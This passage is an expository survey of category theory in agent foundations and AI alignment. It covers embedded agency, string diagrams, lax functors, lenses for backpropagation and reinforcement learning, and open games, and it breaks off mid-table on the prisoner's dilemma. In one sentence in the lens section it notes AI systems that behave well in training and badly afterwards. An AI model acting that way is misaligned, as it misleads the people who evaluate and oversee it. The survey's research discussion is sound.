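# Category theory and compositional methods in the theory of agents and AI alignment

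## What agent foundations asked and what category theory brings

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how processes and structures combine. Algebraic topologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century, and applied category theorists now use it to describe electrical circuits, databases, games and probabilistic reasoning. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want of them. Researchers in its most theoretical branch, agent foundations, ask what an agent is and what it would mean for one to reason and decide well. Since about 2020, a small number of researchers have worked on both subjects at once, in the hope that category theory could supply something the older theory of agents lacks.

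### MIRI's questions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, set the agenda for agent foundations. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the technical problems, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) regrouped them. Both address four questions. How should an agent choose when someone else can predict its choice, or runs a copy of the same program, so that the two choices match although neither causes the other? How should it reason about itself when it might work out its own next action in advance? What could justify it in trusting a more intelligent successor whose moves it cannot compute beforehand? And how can it learn and act inside a world that contains it and is too large for it to model fully?

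Ordinary decision theory has trouble with all of these for much the same reason. In it, an agent picks the action with the highest score, where the score is a function of the action. This requires the agent to be separate from its environment and to interact with it only through fixed channels, as a player interacts with a video game through a screen and a controller. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". An agent made of the same material as its environment has no such function to maximise, because the action it will take is already a fact about the world it is reasoning about.

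Category theorists have many ways to describe systems, their boundaries, and what happens when two systems join along a boundary.

### Recipes, diagrams and translations

*Categories for the practising physicist* (Coecke and Paquette, 2009) works through an example from cooking. The objects are a raw potato, a boiled potato and a bowl of mash. An arrow is a process that turns one object into another. Boiling goes from the raw potato to the boiled one, and mashing goes from the boiled potato to the bowl of mash. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a longer arrow, here "boil, then mash". Mashing can't be the first step for a raw potato because no mashing arrow starts there. Every object also has an arrow that does nothing to it, and a chain of three arrows gives the same result whether the first two or the last two are grouped together. A *category* consists of objects,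 arrows, and a rule for composing arrows that obeys these two conditions. Coecke and Paquette treat two processes as equal if they have the same effect on every state the ingredient can be in, so the brand of the pan doesn't matter.

Cooks also do things at the same time. Write g ∘ f for "f first, then g", and f ⊗ h for "f alongside h". A category with such a side-by-side operation is a *symmetric monoidal category*, provided that it also has an empty object (no ingredients at all) and lets neighbours swap places. One law ties the two ways of combining together:

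(g ∘ f) ⊗ (k ∘ h) = (g ⊗ k) ∘ (f ⊗ h)

Let f be boiling a potato, g mashing it, h peeling a carrot and k frying it. The left side describes two cooks, each finishing one vegetable. The right side describes two stages, first boiling alongside peeling, then mashing alongside frying. By the law, these are the same recipe, so a cook may boil the potato before or after frying the carrot.

A *string diagram* draws each object as a wire and each process as a box on the wires it uses. Both sides of the equation have the same diagram, with two boxes on the potato wire next to two boxes on the carrot wire. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) restates the theorem that two arrows can be proved equal from the laws of a symmetric monoidal category exactly when they have the same diagram. Redrawing a diagram by sliding boxes along wires is therefore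 a proof, and an engineer can use it without writing out any algebra. *String Diagrams for Assembly Planning* (2019) uses the same boxes and wires to produce construction plans.

So far a diagram gives only the shape of a recipe. A *functor* interprets the diagram in another category. It sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and it preserves composition, so that F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f). In *Monoidal Context Theory* (2024), Román draws the recipe for crema di mascarpone as a string diagram and points out that choosing an interpretation for each ingredient and each basic step fixes the interpretation of every recipe built from those steps.

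Price gives a simple example of a functor. Each step in a recipe maps to its cost, and costs add both in sequence and in parallel, so the total is the same however the recipe is divided. Time does not give a functor if each step maps to a single number of minutes, with times added in sequence and the longer time taken in parallel. Suppose a cook boils a potato for 20 minutes and then mashes it for 5, while another peels a carrot for 5 minutes and then fries it for 20. Each vegetable takes 25 minutes, so applying the rule to each vegetable first gives a total of 25. If we apply it to each stage first, boiling alongside peeling takes 20 minutes and mashing alongside frying takes another 20, for a total of 40. Both calculations are for the same diagram, so a functor would have to give the same total. Recording a separate time for each route from an ingredient to a dish makes the assignment a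 functor.

### When the whole has more than its parts

Price is *compositional* because the price of a whole can be computed from the prices of its parts and the way they fit together. Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues (2023) caution in *Obstructions to Compositionality* that the field has no agreed definition of the word and that its meaning varies between applications. This report uses it in the sense those meanings share. *Rewriting Structured Cospans* (2019) describes it more briefly as "the opposite of emergent".

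*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018), a textbook of applied category theory, gives an example in which compositionality fails with only three points, numbered 1, 2 and 3. System A links 1 to 2 and leaves 3 alone. System B links 2 to 3 and leaves 1 alone. Joining the systems pools their links and also links any points connected by a chain. If we ask whether 1 is linked to 3, the answer is no for A and for B, but yes for the joined system.

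Fong and Spivak read the points as people and the links as contacts that could spread a disease. Two local authorities each look for a chain from an infected person to a vulnerable one, and each truthfully reports that it found none. An official who combines the two reports concludes that the vulnerable person is safe, while an official who combines the raw contact data finds the chain. The reports leave out the person in the middle of the chain, who is the only thing the two systems share. No way of combining the reports can recover that information, so the authorities have to report more.

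What survives is an inequality. Write Φ for the question, ∨ for joining (and, between answers, for "or"), and let "no" count as less than "yes". Then

Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B) ≤ Φ(A ∨ B)

holds for every pair of systems, and in the example it is strict. If either part contains the chain then so does the whole, but the whole may contain a chain that neither part does. A *lax functor* is the general form of this situation. Where an ordinary functor demands that F(g ∘ f) equal F(g) ∘ F(f), a lax one asks only for a comparison that runs from what the parts yield to what the whole has. Between yes-or-no answers the comparison is simply "less than or equal". Puca and colleagues spell out the practical meaning: a lax functor lets one derive facts about the whole from facts about the parts, an oplax functor (whose comparison runs the other way) lets one derive facts about the parts from the whole, and if the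 comparison is exact each determines the other. Laxity is therefore lopsided. A chain that one authority finds is still there after the merger. An all-clear need not be, and the all-clear is the finding that people concerned with safety usually want.

In the three-point case, the official can put the chain together if each authority also reports who is linked to person 2. This repair stops working once a path can cross the boundary more than once. Puca and colleagues show this with two open graphs, which have marked points on a left and a right side where other graphs can attach. Graph G has one entrance, graph H has one exit, and the two share three points called top, middle and bottom. In G, the entrance leads to top, and a separate path leads from middle to bottom. In H, top leads to middle, and bottom leads to the exit. Suppose each graph's record lists only which points on its left side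 reach which points on its right. G's only entry is then entrance to top, and H's is bottom to exit. Composing the records gives no path from entrance to exit, because G's entry ends at top and H's starts at bottom. But the joined graph does have such a path, which runs through G to top, through H to middle, back through G to bottom, and through H to the exit.

The same thing happens in Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as transitions fire. *Open Petri Nets* (2018) shows that the record of which arrangements of tokens can lead to which others is only lax for nets joined in sequence, because a token can leave the first net, return and leave again. The record is exact for nets placed side by side.

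Hedges, one of the originators of open games (pieces of a game that join into larger games), asked fellow category theorists on a public chat server how bad the gap is in a given case, and called this a "grand challenge". In his experience, people note that a functor is lax and move on, but he wanted a mathematical object that measures the emergent behaviour. Eigil Rischel pointed out that for graphs the gap closes once the record also covers links between points on the same side, such as middle to bottom in G. Hedges conceded that he had lost his best example and that good new ones were surprisingly hard to find.

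Puca and colleagues built a ranked list of obstructions for each join. For G and H the list has one non-trivial entry, the missing pair "entrance to exit", and merging top with bottom in G removes it. They describe their examples as proofs of concept. They also point out that a gap can be welcome. In quantum theory, laxity leaves room for entangled states, which no pair of separate states reproduces. *Algorithmic and Extremal Obstructions Through the Language of Cohomology* (2024) raises the worry that detecting a failure of compositionality is of little practical use without general methods for fixing it.

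### The 2021 summit

The two communities met formally in May 2021 at an online summit called "Finding the Right Abstractions". It grew out of exchanges between MIRI and the Topos Institute, a research institute for applied category theory. David Spivak of Topos organised it with Andrew Critch and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant. Spivak's *Cultivating Strategies* (2021) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000 for the summit. The announcement, Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), described a "hammer and nail situation" in which category theorists had tools for building abstractions and many safety researchers felt they lacked good abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimisation.

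The participants heard fourteen lectures over six mornings. Several dealt with how to divide up the world before reasoning about it. Garrabrant presented finite factored sets, which recover much of the standard theory of causal inference without taking a list of variables as given. John Wentworth argued that abstractions consist of the information that remains relevant far away. Stuart Armstrong described a category of models and its connection to Cartesian frames, which tabulate an agent's options against its environment's. David Jaz Myers used sheaves, a tool for fitting local data together, to describe models that disagree. Other lectures covered systems that interact or learn. Sophie Libkind joined dynamical systems by wiring outputs to inputs or by sharing resources, Spivak proposed replacing utility functions with the cultivation of strategies, and Alexander Oldenziel covered information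 geometry. St Clere Smithe (2021), who came from computational neuroscience, wanted a "compositional lingua franca" for combining models of the mind.

John Baez lectured on symmetric monoidal categories as a common language for open systems, Evan Patterson on categorical logic, and Valeria de Paiva on a categorical account of problems and their solutions. The remaining talks were more practical. Critch asked how to ensure that the teams behind AI breakthroughs have considered the risks, Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed truthful AI, and Kristjan Korjus described software that negotiates contracts.

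The organisers had also engaged a category theorist, Joseph Hirsh, to record the event. His *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes an exchange he kept hearing between lectures. A safety researcher would pose a question, and someone else, often a category theorist, would take apart the concept it rested on instead of trying to answer it. When someone wanted to control AI, the reply was to ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of the room or the temperature controls the thermostat. When someone warned about an AI that pursues the wrong goal single-mindedly, the reply was to ask whether a large profit-maximising corporation already does that. Hirsh agreed with the category theorists on the philosophy, but he thought such replies must be frustrating for people with an urgent problem. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard nobody explicitly move from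 dissecting the concepts to providing tools.

Hirsh drew an analogy with Russell's paradox, which arises if any description can define a set. Mathematicians escaped it by specifying which constructions yield sets, and Hirsh suggested that explicit structure might similarly replace sweeping assumptions about truth, intelligence or control. He counted Garrabrant's lecture as a case where this had already worked, and proposed a second summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", to find out whether any of the other abstractions were suited to the task.

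By then MIRI itself was cutting back its alignment research, a reduction that began in late 2020 (MIRI, 2024). Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that it had eliminated its agent foundations team. Interest in the team's questions and in category theory continued. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026), a discussion opened that March by a user called Moby-Dick, Jonty Male wrote that agent foundations was drawing more and more on applied category theory. Baez wrote that most people who combine category theory with AI safety work in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme. He added that the programme is not quite about alignment, but aims at systems that people can instruct exactly and then check.

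Whether agent foundations needs a language for connecting theories depends partly on what one thinks is missing. The essay *We are confused about agency* holds, with about 65% confidence, that its title is false. On this view, most of the necessary concepts already exist, but they are scattered across statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory, and few people can see how they connect. St Clere Smithe's lingua franca, or something like it, would be useful if this is right. A critic answered that the anomalies in expected utility theory point to a better paradigm that nobody has found yet. In that case, translating between existing theories will not by itself produce the missing idea, though it could show more precisely where they conflict.

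A string diagram represents an agent as a box with labelled wires, but Demski and Garrabrant say an embedded agent has no clean input and output channels. A theory that starts from the box may therefore assume away the hardest of MIRI's questions. So we need to ask what each construction offers that the decision theory programme did not, and how much of that anyone has delivered.

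## Lenses: composing systems that act and receive feedback

An agent acts and then receives feedback, such as a reward or a correction, which it can use to act differently next time. To build agents out of parts, we need arrows that carry information in both directions. The most common choice is the *lens*, which came out of research on databases and programming languages.

Suppose a customer's record holds a name, an address and a phone number, and a screen displays only the phone number. One function reads the number from the record. When someone types a new number on the screen, a second function writes it into the record. The second function has to take the old record as well as the new number, because the number doesn't contain the name and address.

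A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) is a pair of functions of this kind:

forward, f : X → Y

backward, f′ : X × R → S

The prime marks the backward map, not a derivative. In the example, X and S are both the set of records, and Y and R are both the set of phone numbers. *Categorical Tools for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the letters an interpretation suited to agents, in which a process observes something in X, makes a move in Y, receives a reward in R, and passes back in S a measure of how well things went.

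Two lenses compose when the second starts where the first ends. If (g, g′) is a lens from (Y, R) to (Z, Q), the composite is

forward: x ↦ g(f(x))

backward: (x, q) ↦ f′(x, g′(f(x), q))

The feedback q arrives at the output of the second lens, so it goes through g′ first and then f′. Each backward map also receives its own lens's forward input, which is x for f′ and f(x) for g′.

### The chain rule as lens composition

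Training a neural network works this way. A network is a chain of functions with adjustable numbers called weights. *Backpropagation*, the standard method for finding how much each weight contributed to an error, starts from the output and works back through the chain.

Any differentiable function f becomes a lens if we give it a backward map that multiplies the incoming feedback r by the slope of f at x. The feedback r is the rate at which the error rises with the output of f, and the product is the rate at which the error rises with the input. The backward map needs x because the slope usually depends on it (the slope of x² is 2x). Composing the lens for f with the lens for a second function g multiplies the feedback by the slope of g at f(x) and then by the slope of f at x. By the chain rule, this is the same as multiplying by the slope of the composite function. Turning functions into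 lenses therefore preserves composition, which makes it a functor.

In a simple example, a network has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by one weight. The input is 2, the weights are 3 and 0.5, and the target is 4. The error is half the squared difference between output and target. The output is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3, so the error is 0.5. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 3 − 4 = −1, which the second layer receives as feedback.

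| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 6 |
| Weight | 3 | 0.5 |
| Output | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback received | −0.5 | −1 |
| Feedback for the weight (input × feedback received) | −1 | −6 |
| Feedback passed back (weight × feedback received) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| New weight at learning rate 0.01 | 3.01 | 0.56 |

*Gradient descent* subtracts the learning rate times the feedback from each weight. The new weights give an output of 2 × 3.01 × 0.56, or about 3.37, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. Neither layer used any information about the other except the numbers passed between them.

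Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) reached this picture in *Backprop as Functor* by asking whether a learning algorithm for functions from A to B and another for functions from B to C can be joined into one for functions from A to C. They can't be joined if each has only a function to adjust and a rule for adjusting it, because the training data for the whole are pairs (a, c) and the first algorithm needs pairs (a, b). Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras therefore add a *request function*, which takes the second algorithm's input and target and returns an input that would have been better. In the example, the second layer received 6 and requests 6 − 0.5 × (3 − 4) = 6.5. The first layer then trains on the pair (2, 6.5), and its weight moves to 3.01 as before.

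Their main theorem is that, for a fixed step size and a suitable error function, gradient descent is a functor from parametrised functions to learning algorithms. This means that composing functions and then training the result gives the same updates as turning each function into a learner and composing the learners. An error function is suitable if, for any given output, the slope of the error determines the target. Squared error meets this condition, but cross-entropy, a common error function for classification, narrowly fails it because its slope is undefined when the output is exactly 0 or 1.

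That condition is needed because a request is a corrected value, and computing one requires inverting the slope. A lens that passes slopes back directly requires no inversion. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021) uses this later approach. It covers cross-entropy, gradient descent with momentum, and learning in Boolean circuits, where the signals are bits.

### Para: separating the learner from what it learns

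Something outside the network sets the weights in the table, rather than the previous layer, and the *Para construction* records this. A parametrised map from X to Y is a set P of parameters together with an ordinary function P × X → Y. When such maps compose, each map's output becomes the next map's input, while the parameters accumulate, so a chain of two maps has a pair of parameters, one from each map.

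Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, apply this construction to lenses. The result has an extra port on the side. On the forward pass a parameter comes in through the port, and on the backward pass feedback about the parameter goes out:

forward: P × X → Y

backward: P × X × R → P′ × S

In the example, −1 and −6 come out of the two ports. Gradient descent is a separate lens plugged into each port. Its forward map passes the weight p through unchanged, and its backward map takes p and the feedback d and returns p − αd, where α is the learning rate. The network determines which functions are available and the lens on the port determines how to search among them, so either can be changed without changing the other.

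Several familiar training methods differ only in what is plugged in:

- With the sign reversed, the port lens performs gradient *ascent*, and one step takes the example's output from 3 down to about 2.63. Capucci and colleagues use such a pair to describe generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another scores how realistic they look. Both receive the same training signal, and one descends while the other ascends.
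- To make two layers share a weight, the port lens copies the weight forward and adds the two pieces of feedback on the way back. If both layers in the example shared a weight w, the output would be w²x, with slope 2wx, and each copy would contribute wx.
- To freeze the first weight and train only the second, the port lens sends q forward to the pair (3, q) and keeps only the second piece of feedback. One step then gives 3.36. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats methods for retraining networks through a smaller set of parameters in this way. The forward half of the port lens determines which weights a method can reach, and the backward half determines how it moves among them.

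We can also keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, using the gradient of −1.5 that the backward pass returns for it. The input becomes 2.015 and the output about 3.02. In an image classifier this is called deep dreaming, and it changes a picture so that the network gives it a higher score for, say, "cat".

In each layer of the network, the backward map comes from the forward map by taking a derivative. The gradient descent lens is an exception, since differentiating its forward map, which returns p unchanged, would give a backward map that returns d unchanged instead of p − αd. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* also describes a family of methods in which someone specifies the backward map directly. The definition of a lens allows this because it doesn't restrict how the two maps relate, so it also doesn't guarantee that the feedback improves anything.

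### Categorical cybernetics

The work on parametrised lenses became part of a research programme called *categorical cybernetics*. Hedges coined the name in 2019, according to Capucci (2023), in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics*, and several of the people involved worked together at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, from the nonprofit CyberCat Institute, defines cybernetics as the control theory of complex systems. It lists the processes that the institute's founders have put on a common foundation: backpropagation, value iteration, Bayesian inference, filtering, and the process behind compositional game theory. The post does not yet explain why this matters. Part of the answer is software, and the institute has been publishing the design of a programming language in which every program is a generalised lens.

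### Value iteration, one step at a time

Value iteration comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set X of states, a set of actions, a rule f(x, a) for the next state and a reward U(x, a). A policy π picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward from there on, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor β between 0 and 1.

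Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, turn a policy into a lens from (X, ℝ) to (X, ℝ):

forward: x ↦ f(x, π(x))

backward: (x, v) ↦ U(x, π(x)) + βv

The forward map takes one step. The backward map receives an estimate v of everything that comes after the step, discounts it, and adds the reward for the step itself. A guess V₀ at the value of every state is also a lens. It runs from (X, ℝ) to a trivial pair with nothing in it to observe or report, and all it does is return the number V₀(x). Composing the two lenses gives a new guess:

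V₁(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV₀(f(x, π(x)))

This is the standard formula for improving an estimate of a policy's value, and each added lens makes the estimate include rewards one step further ahead. Suppose a corridor has three squares, with an exit beyond square 1. The policy is to walk towards the exit, leaving earns a reward of 1, β is 0.9, and V₀ is zero everywhere. After one composition, square 1 has value 1 and the others have value 0. After two, square 2 has value 0.9. After three, square 3 has value 0.81, and further compositions change nothing.

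Value iteration also changes the policy. In each round, it picks the best action in every state according to the current guess of the values, then composes with the lens for the resulting policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual version, which combines both steps by taking a maximum over actions and converges to the best achievable values from any starting guess.

Only one of the two steps in each round is composition, however. In the later *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024) found that the step that picks the best action doesn't come from composing with any lens or generalised lens. A lens goes forward once and gets one number back, whereas picking the best action requires comparing the numbers that would come back from every action. The older notation hid this difference, because the literature on dynamic programming,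 the family of methods that includes value iteration, treats the two steps as similar operators.

### When a lens is not enough

The corridor has no randomness. If the forward map is random, the composition formula for lenses can give the wrong answer because f(x) appears in it twice, once on the way forward and once on the way back.

Let f toss a fair coin and let g show the result to someone, who repeats it back. The backward map g′ returns 1 if the reply matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. The reply always matches, so g′ should always return 1. But if we compute f(x) again on the backward pass, we toss the coin a second time, and the new toss matches the reply only half the time, so the formula gives an average of one half.

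An *optic* avoids this by keeping a record. It has a third component M, called the residual, and two maps:

forward: X → M ⊗ Y

backward: M ⊗ R → S

The forward map stores in M whatever the backward map will need, which here is the result of the toss. For ordinary functions, storing a copy of the input is always enough, because anything else can be recomputed from it, so optics are the same as lenses. The two differ for random processes. For example, an agent with a random policy has to record which action it took so that the backward pass uses the right reward. In Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's version for random processes, the forward maps are random and the backward maps take averages. They draw these optics as string diagrams, but note that nobody had fully formalised the diagrams for this mixed case.

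### The RL lens and Q-learning

Value iteration assumes that the agent knows f and U, but *Q-learning* doesn't. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a) of how good each action seems in each state, acts, and corrects the table from experience. The theory in the 2022 paper did not cover Q-learning, because Q-learning uses the process only as a black box and the table only as an ordinary function.

The 2024 paper brings it in with a construction that the authors call the RL lens. The forward map turns a Q-table into a policy. The agent uses the policy in its environment, which returns a sample (s, a, r, s′) consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The backward map combines the sample with the table to produce a target for one entry:

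target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where γ is the discount factor. A separate update rule then moves the entry part of the way to the target. Say Q(s, a) is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best entry for the next state is 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the update goes a tenth of the way, the new entry is 2.35. The revised table goes back to the start, and the loop repeats.

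The main benefit is that well-known algorithms become variations on one diagram. Q-learning combines samples with *bootstrapping*, which means using the table's own estimates in the target. CyberCat Institute (2024) notes that removing the bootstrapping gives a Monte Carlo method, which learns from observed rewards alone, and removing the samples gives value iteration. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, sets its target using the action the agent actually takes next. Its diagram has the same policy in the two places where Q-learning's has different ones. Replacing the environment with a process that ignores the agent's actions and returns recorded experience gives a diagram for learning from a fixed dataset.

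The diagrams make the unification look more complete than it is. In SARSA, calculating the target, r + γv, is itself a lens because it reads only one table entry. Q-learning takes a maximum over several entries, so its target remains an ordinary function inside the larger lens. The final update also happens outside the optics framework.

### Is this a theory of agents?

Most of what these papers derive was already known. Fong and colleagues say the proof of their theorem amounts to observing that the chain rule is functorial, and the formula for improving a value function was in textbooks long before anyone composed optics. One new result is that the functor theorem holds for every differentiable parametrised function, so a network can be divided in any way, not only layer by layer. Another is that picking the best action is not an optic, which shows a limit of the framework.

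The most ambitious recent work is Spivak's *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026), which adds two things to a parametrised lens: a *potential*, a number that acts as energy in mechanics and as error in learning, and a rule that turns the potential's slope into motion. Its central new theorem converts a two-way interface into a single object while respecting composition up to a lax comparison. This lets one diagram have more than one behaviour. For a row of particles joined by springs, a rule that stores only positions yields the heat equation, and a rule that also stores momentum yields the wave equation. For a neural network, the first rule yields gradient descent. Adding a potential that grows with the size of the weights yields weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The paper's contribution is new machinery for deriving these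 known equations and algorithms from the same source. Work also continues in reinforcement learning, including Rodríguez Sakamoto's PhD thesis, *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The framework does not address whether learning works. If the learning rate in the earlier two-layer network is 1 instead of 0.01, the weights become 4 and 6.5, and the output jumps from 3 to 52 when the target is 4. The lenses still compose, and the functor theorem still holds, as it does for any positive learning rate. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not require learners to converge. They suggest that extra laws might pick out the learners that do, just as programmers' lenses have laws for good behaviour.

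Value iteration converges, but the proof comes from outside the category. Each round shrinks the largest gap between two guesses to at most β times its previous size, so repeated rounds bring all guesses towards one answer. Proving this inside the category would require a notion of distance between optics that is compatible with composition. In 2022 Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto did not know whether a suitable one existed, and in 2024 they again left the question for future work.

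The lens description leaves out generalisation, meaning performance on data that a network has not trained on. A network that has memorised its training examples and one that has found the pattern behind them can have the same inputs, outputs and parameters, and they compose by the same rule. This is a serious gap for AI safety, because in many of the worrying failures a system behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

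Other omissions look more like unfinished mathematics. Composition means doing one thing after another, so time comes in steps, and Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call continuous time a serious challenge. The available actions also often depend on the state, as legal moves in chess depend on the position. Modelling this requires *dependent* optics, which mathematicians only partly understand, according to Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's 2024 paper.

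It is unclear whether anything in the framework distinguishes an agent from other systems. Spivak observes that squared error is the energy of a spring that ties a prediction to its label, which means the theory treats a row of springs and a learner alike. Capucci and colleagues regard agency as a property of the model, not of the system modelled, because a parametrised map is an ordinary map with one input drawn as the parameter. For example, a thermostat's output depends on its dial and on the temperature of the room. We can describe it as controlled by a person if we draw the dial as the parameter, or by the room if we draw the temperature as the parameter. Hirsh heard category theorists make the same point about thermostats at the 2021 summit. In Para, the modeller makes this choice explicitly, so Para cannot be used to find the boundary between an embedded agent and its environment,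 which is the main difficulty with such agents.

Parametrised optics on their own also don't include anything that uses the feedback. Capucci and colleagues identify this gap and fill it differently for each application. They give a learner an optimiser such as gradient descent, and a player in a game a rule that determines which choices are acceptable, given the payoff each available choice would bring.

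## Open games: building a strategic situation from parts

Game theorists predict how players will behave by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a choice of strategy for each player where nobody can do better by changing only their own. They normally write down the whole game, as a table of payoffs or a tree of moves, and then search it for equilibria. They usually can't combine the solutions of two small games into a solution of a larger one.

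The prisoner's dilemma shows part of the difficulty of building games from parts. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, and both earn less than if they had cooperated. One person making both choices would have cooperated. Cooperation isn't an equilibrium when the players play once, but it can be when they repeat the game forever. So an equilibrium of a whole game need not consist of equilibria of its parts. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) call it "somewhat surprising" that a compositional theory of games exists at all.

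An *open game* is a piece of a game together with a description of how its players would respond in any situation where someone might place it. A list of the piece's equilibria isn't enough, just as it wasn't enough for the two local authorities tracing infections to report only whether they had found a chain.

### Best response in a context

The surroundings of a piece might be any other game, with any number of players, but Ghani and colleagues reduce them to a *context* (x, k). The history x is what happened before the piece began. The *continuation* k is a function that gives the payoff from each outcome the piece could produce. Everything else that matters goes into k, including later moves and the strategies of players elsewhere. For example, a firm choosing a price needs to know its profit at each price, but not how many rivals affect those profits.

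An open game G from (X, S) to (Y, R) has the same kind of boundary as a lens. It consists of four parts:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each of which gives a strategy to every player in the piece
- a play function P : Σ × X → Y
- a coplay function C : Σ × X × R → S
- a best response function B, which takes a context (x, k), with x in X and k : Y → R, and returns a relation between strategy profiles

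Players observe something in X, and the play function runs their strategies on it to produce moves in Y. They then receive payoffs in R. The definition puts no conditions on B, but B is meant to represent best responses. In the context (x, k), a profile σ* is a best response to σ if each player's strategy in σ* is at least as good for that player as any alternative when everyone else keeps to σ. A profile is an equilibrium in that context if it is a best response to itself.

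For a fixed strategy profile, play and coplay are the forward and backward maps of a lens, so an open game is a family of lenses, one for each strategy profile, together with the best response relation. *Compositional game theory* (Hedges, 2018) describes the forward information as physical and the backward information as counterfactual. To choose well, a player has to know what each available move would lead to, including the moves that aren't made.

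The remaining set, S, holds the *coutility*, the least familiar part of the definition. Ghani and colleagues explain it with an example. A buyer receives a bonus and gives part of it to a friend who knows about champagne, asking for a bottle. The friend sees the bonus and the money, deals with a wine shop, and comes back with a bottle. The bottle moves in the opposite direction to the money, and it is coutility from the friend's side and utility from the buyer's. In general, coutility is the value that a piece of a game returns to earlier players, who treat it as the payoff from their own moves.

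Hedges found this definition by brute force rather than deriving it from general principles. He recalls in *The pre-history of open games* that he spent early 2015 testing candidate definitions in the programming language Haskell. After ruling out all but the one he thought least likely, he was convinced that the idea had failed, but the next morning he found that the last candidate worked.

### Decisions, functions and counits

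Ghani and colleagues build games from three kinds of basic piece. Players appear only in the first.

A *decision* is an open game from (X, 1) to (Y, ℝ), where 1 is a one-element set and so carries no information. One player observes x, chooses y, and wants a high number in return. A strategy is a function σ : X → Y, so the play function returns σ(x), and the coplay function returns only the element of 1. In the context (x, k), σ* is a best response if σ*(x) maximises k. The old strategy σ doesn't matter, because a decision contains no other players to respond to. The condition depends on σ* only through its value at the x the player observes.

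A player can follow any rule that takes a continuation and returns a set of acceptable moves. The rule need not maximise anything, so the framework also covers a player who only wants to match what someone else does.

A *function* f : X → Y becomes an open game with no players. It can carry values forward, from (X, 1) to (Y, 1), or backward, from (1, Y) to (1, X). It has one strategy, which is always in equilibrium.

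A *counit* goes from (X, X) to (1, 1). It takes a value travelling forward and sends the same value back. In a string diagram it is a wire that turns round. The counit connects a payoff to the player who cares about it. A payoff function computes a number from the moves, so the number first travels forward, and the counit returns it to the earlier player.

### Joining open games

Suppose G goes from (X, S) to (Y, R) and H goes from (Y, R) to (Z, Q). A strategy profile for the sequential composite H ∘ G is a pair (σ, τ), with σ for G and τ for H. Play and coplay compose as lenses do. Write P_G and C_G for the play and coplay functions of G, and P_H and C_H for those of H. In the context (x, k), the pair (σ*, τ*) is a best response to (σ, τ) if two conditions hold:

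- σ* is a best response to σ in G, in the context (x, k_τ)
- τ* is a best response to τ in H, in the context (P_G(σ, x), k)

where k_τ(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

H has the same future as before, but its past changes because G has now moved. Only the future changes for G. To find what G would get from a move y, we let H play τ after y, use k to find the payoff, and pass that payoff back through H's coplay function.

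In an example from economics, two firms sell the same product, and the market price is 12 minus the total quantity they produce. If each unit costs 3 to make, each firm produces 3 units in equilibrium. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) puts such a pair of firms in a box and attaches a monopolist who supplies their input and sets its price, p. Each firm then produces (12 − p)/3 units. The box returns the supplier's revenue, p × 2(12 − p)/3, as coutility, so the supplier can treat the two competing firms as a payoff function, which it maximises by charging 6.

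For games played at the same time, the context consists of a pair of observations (x₁, x₂) and a function k from pairs of moves to pairs of payoffs. A strategy profile for G₁ ⊗ G₂ is a pair (σ₁, σ₂), and play and coplay run side by side. The pair (σ₁*, σ₂*) is a best response if σ₁* is a best response to σ₁ in the context (x₁, k₁) and σ₂* is a best response to σ₂ in the context (x₂, k₂), where

k₁(y₁) = the first payoff in k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂))

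k₂(y₂) = the second payoff in k(P₁(σ₁, x₁), y₂)

Each piece keeps its own observation, and the other piece's move becomes part of its future.

Both rules use only the best response relations of the parts. The relation for the whole is exact, without the gap that a lax functor leaves. It also agrees with ordinary game theory. Hedges states as the "fundamental theorem" of the subject that closed games (those with boundary (1, 1) on both sides) built from decisions and pieces without players have the same strategy profiles and pure-strategy Nash equilibria as the corresponding finite game trees, in which players may have imperfect information.

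### The prisoner's dilemma from two decisions

Ghani and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
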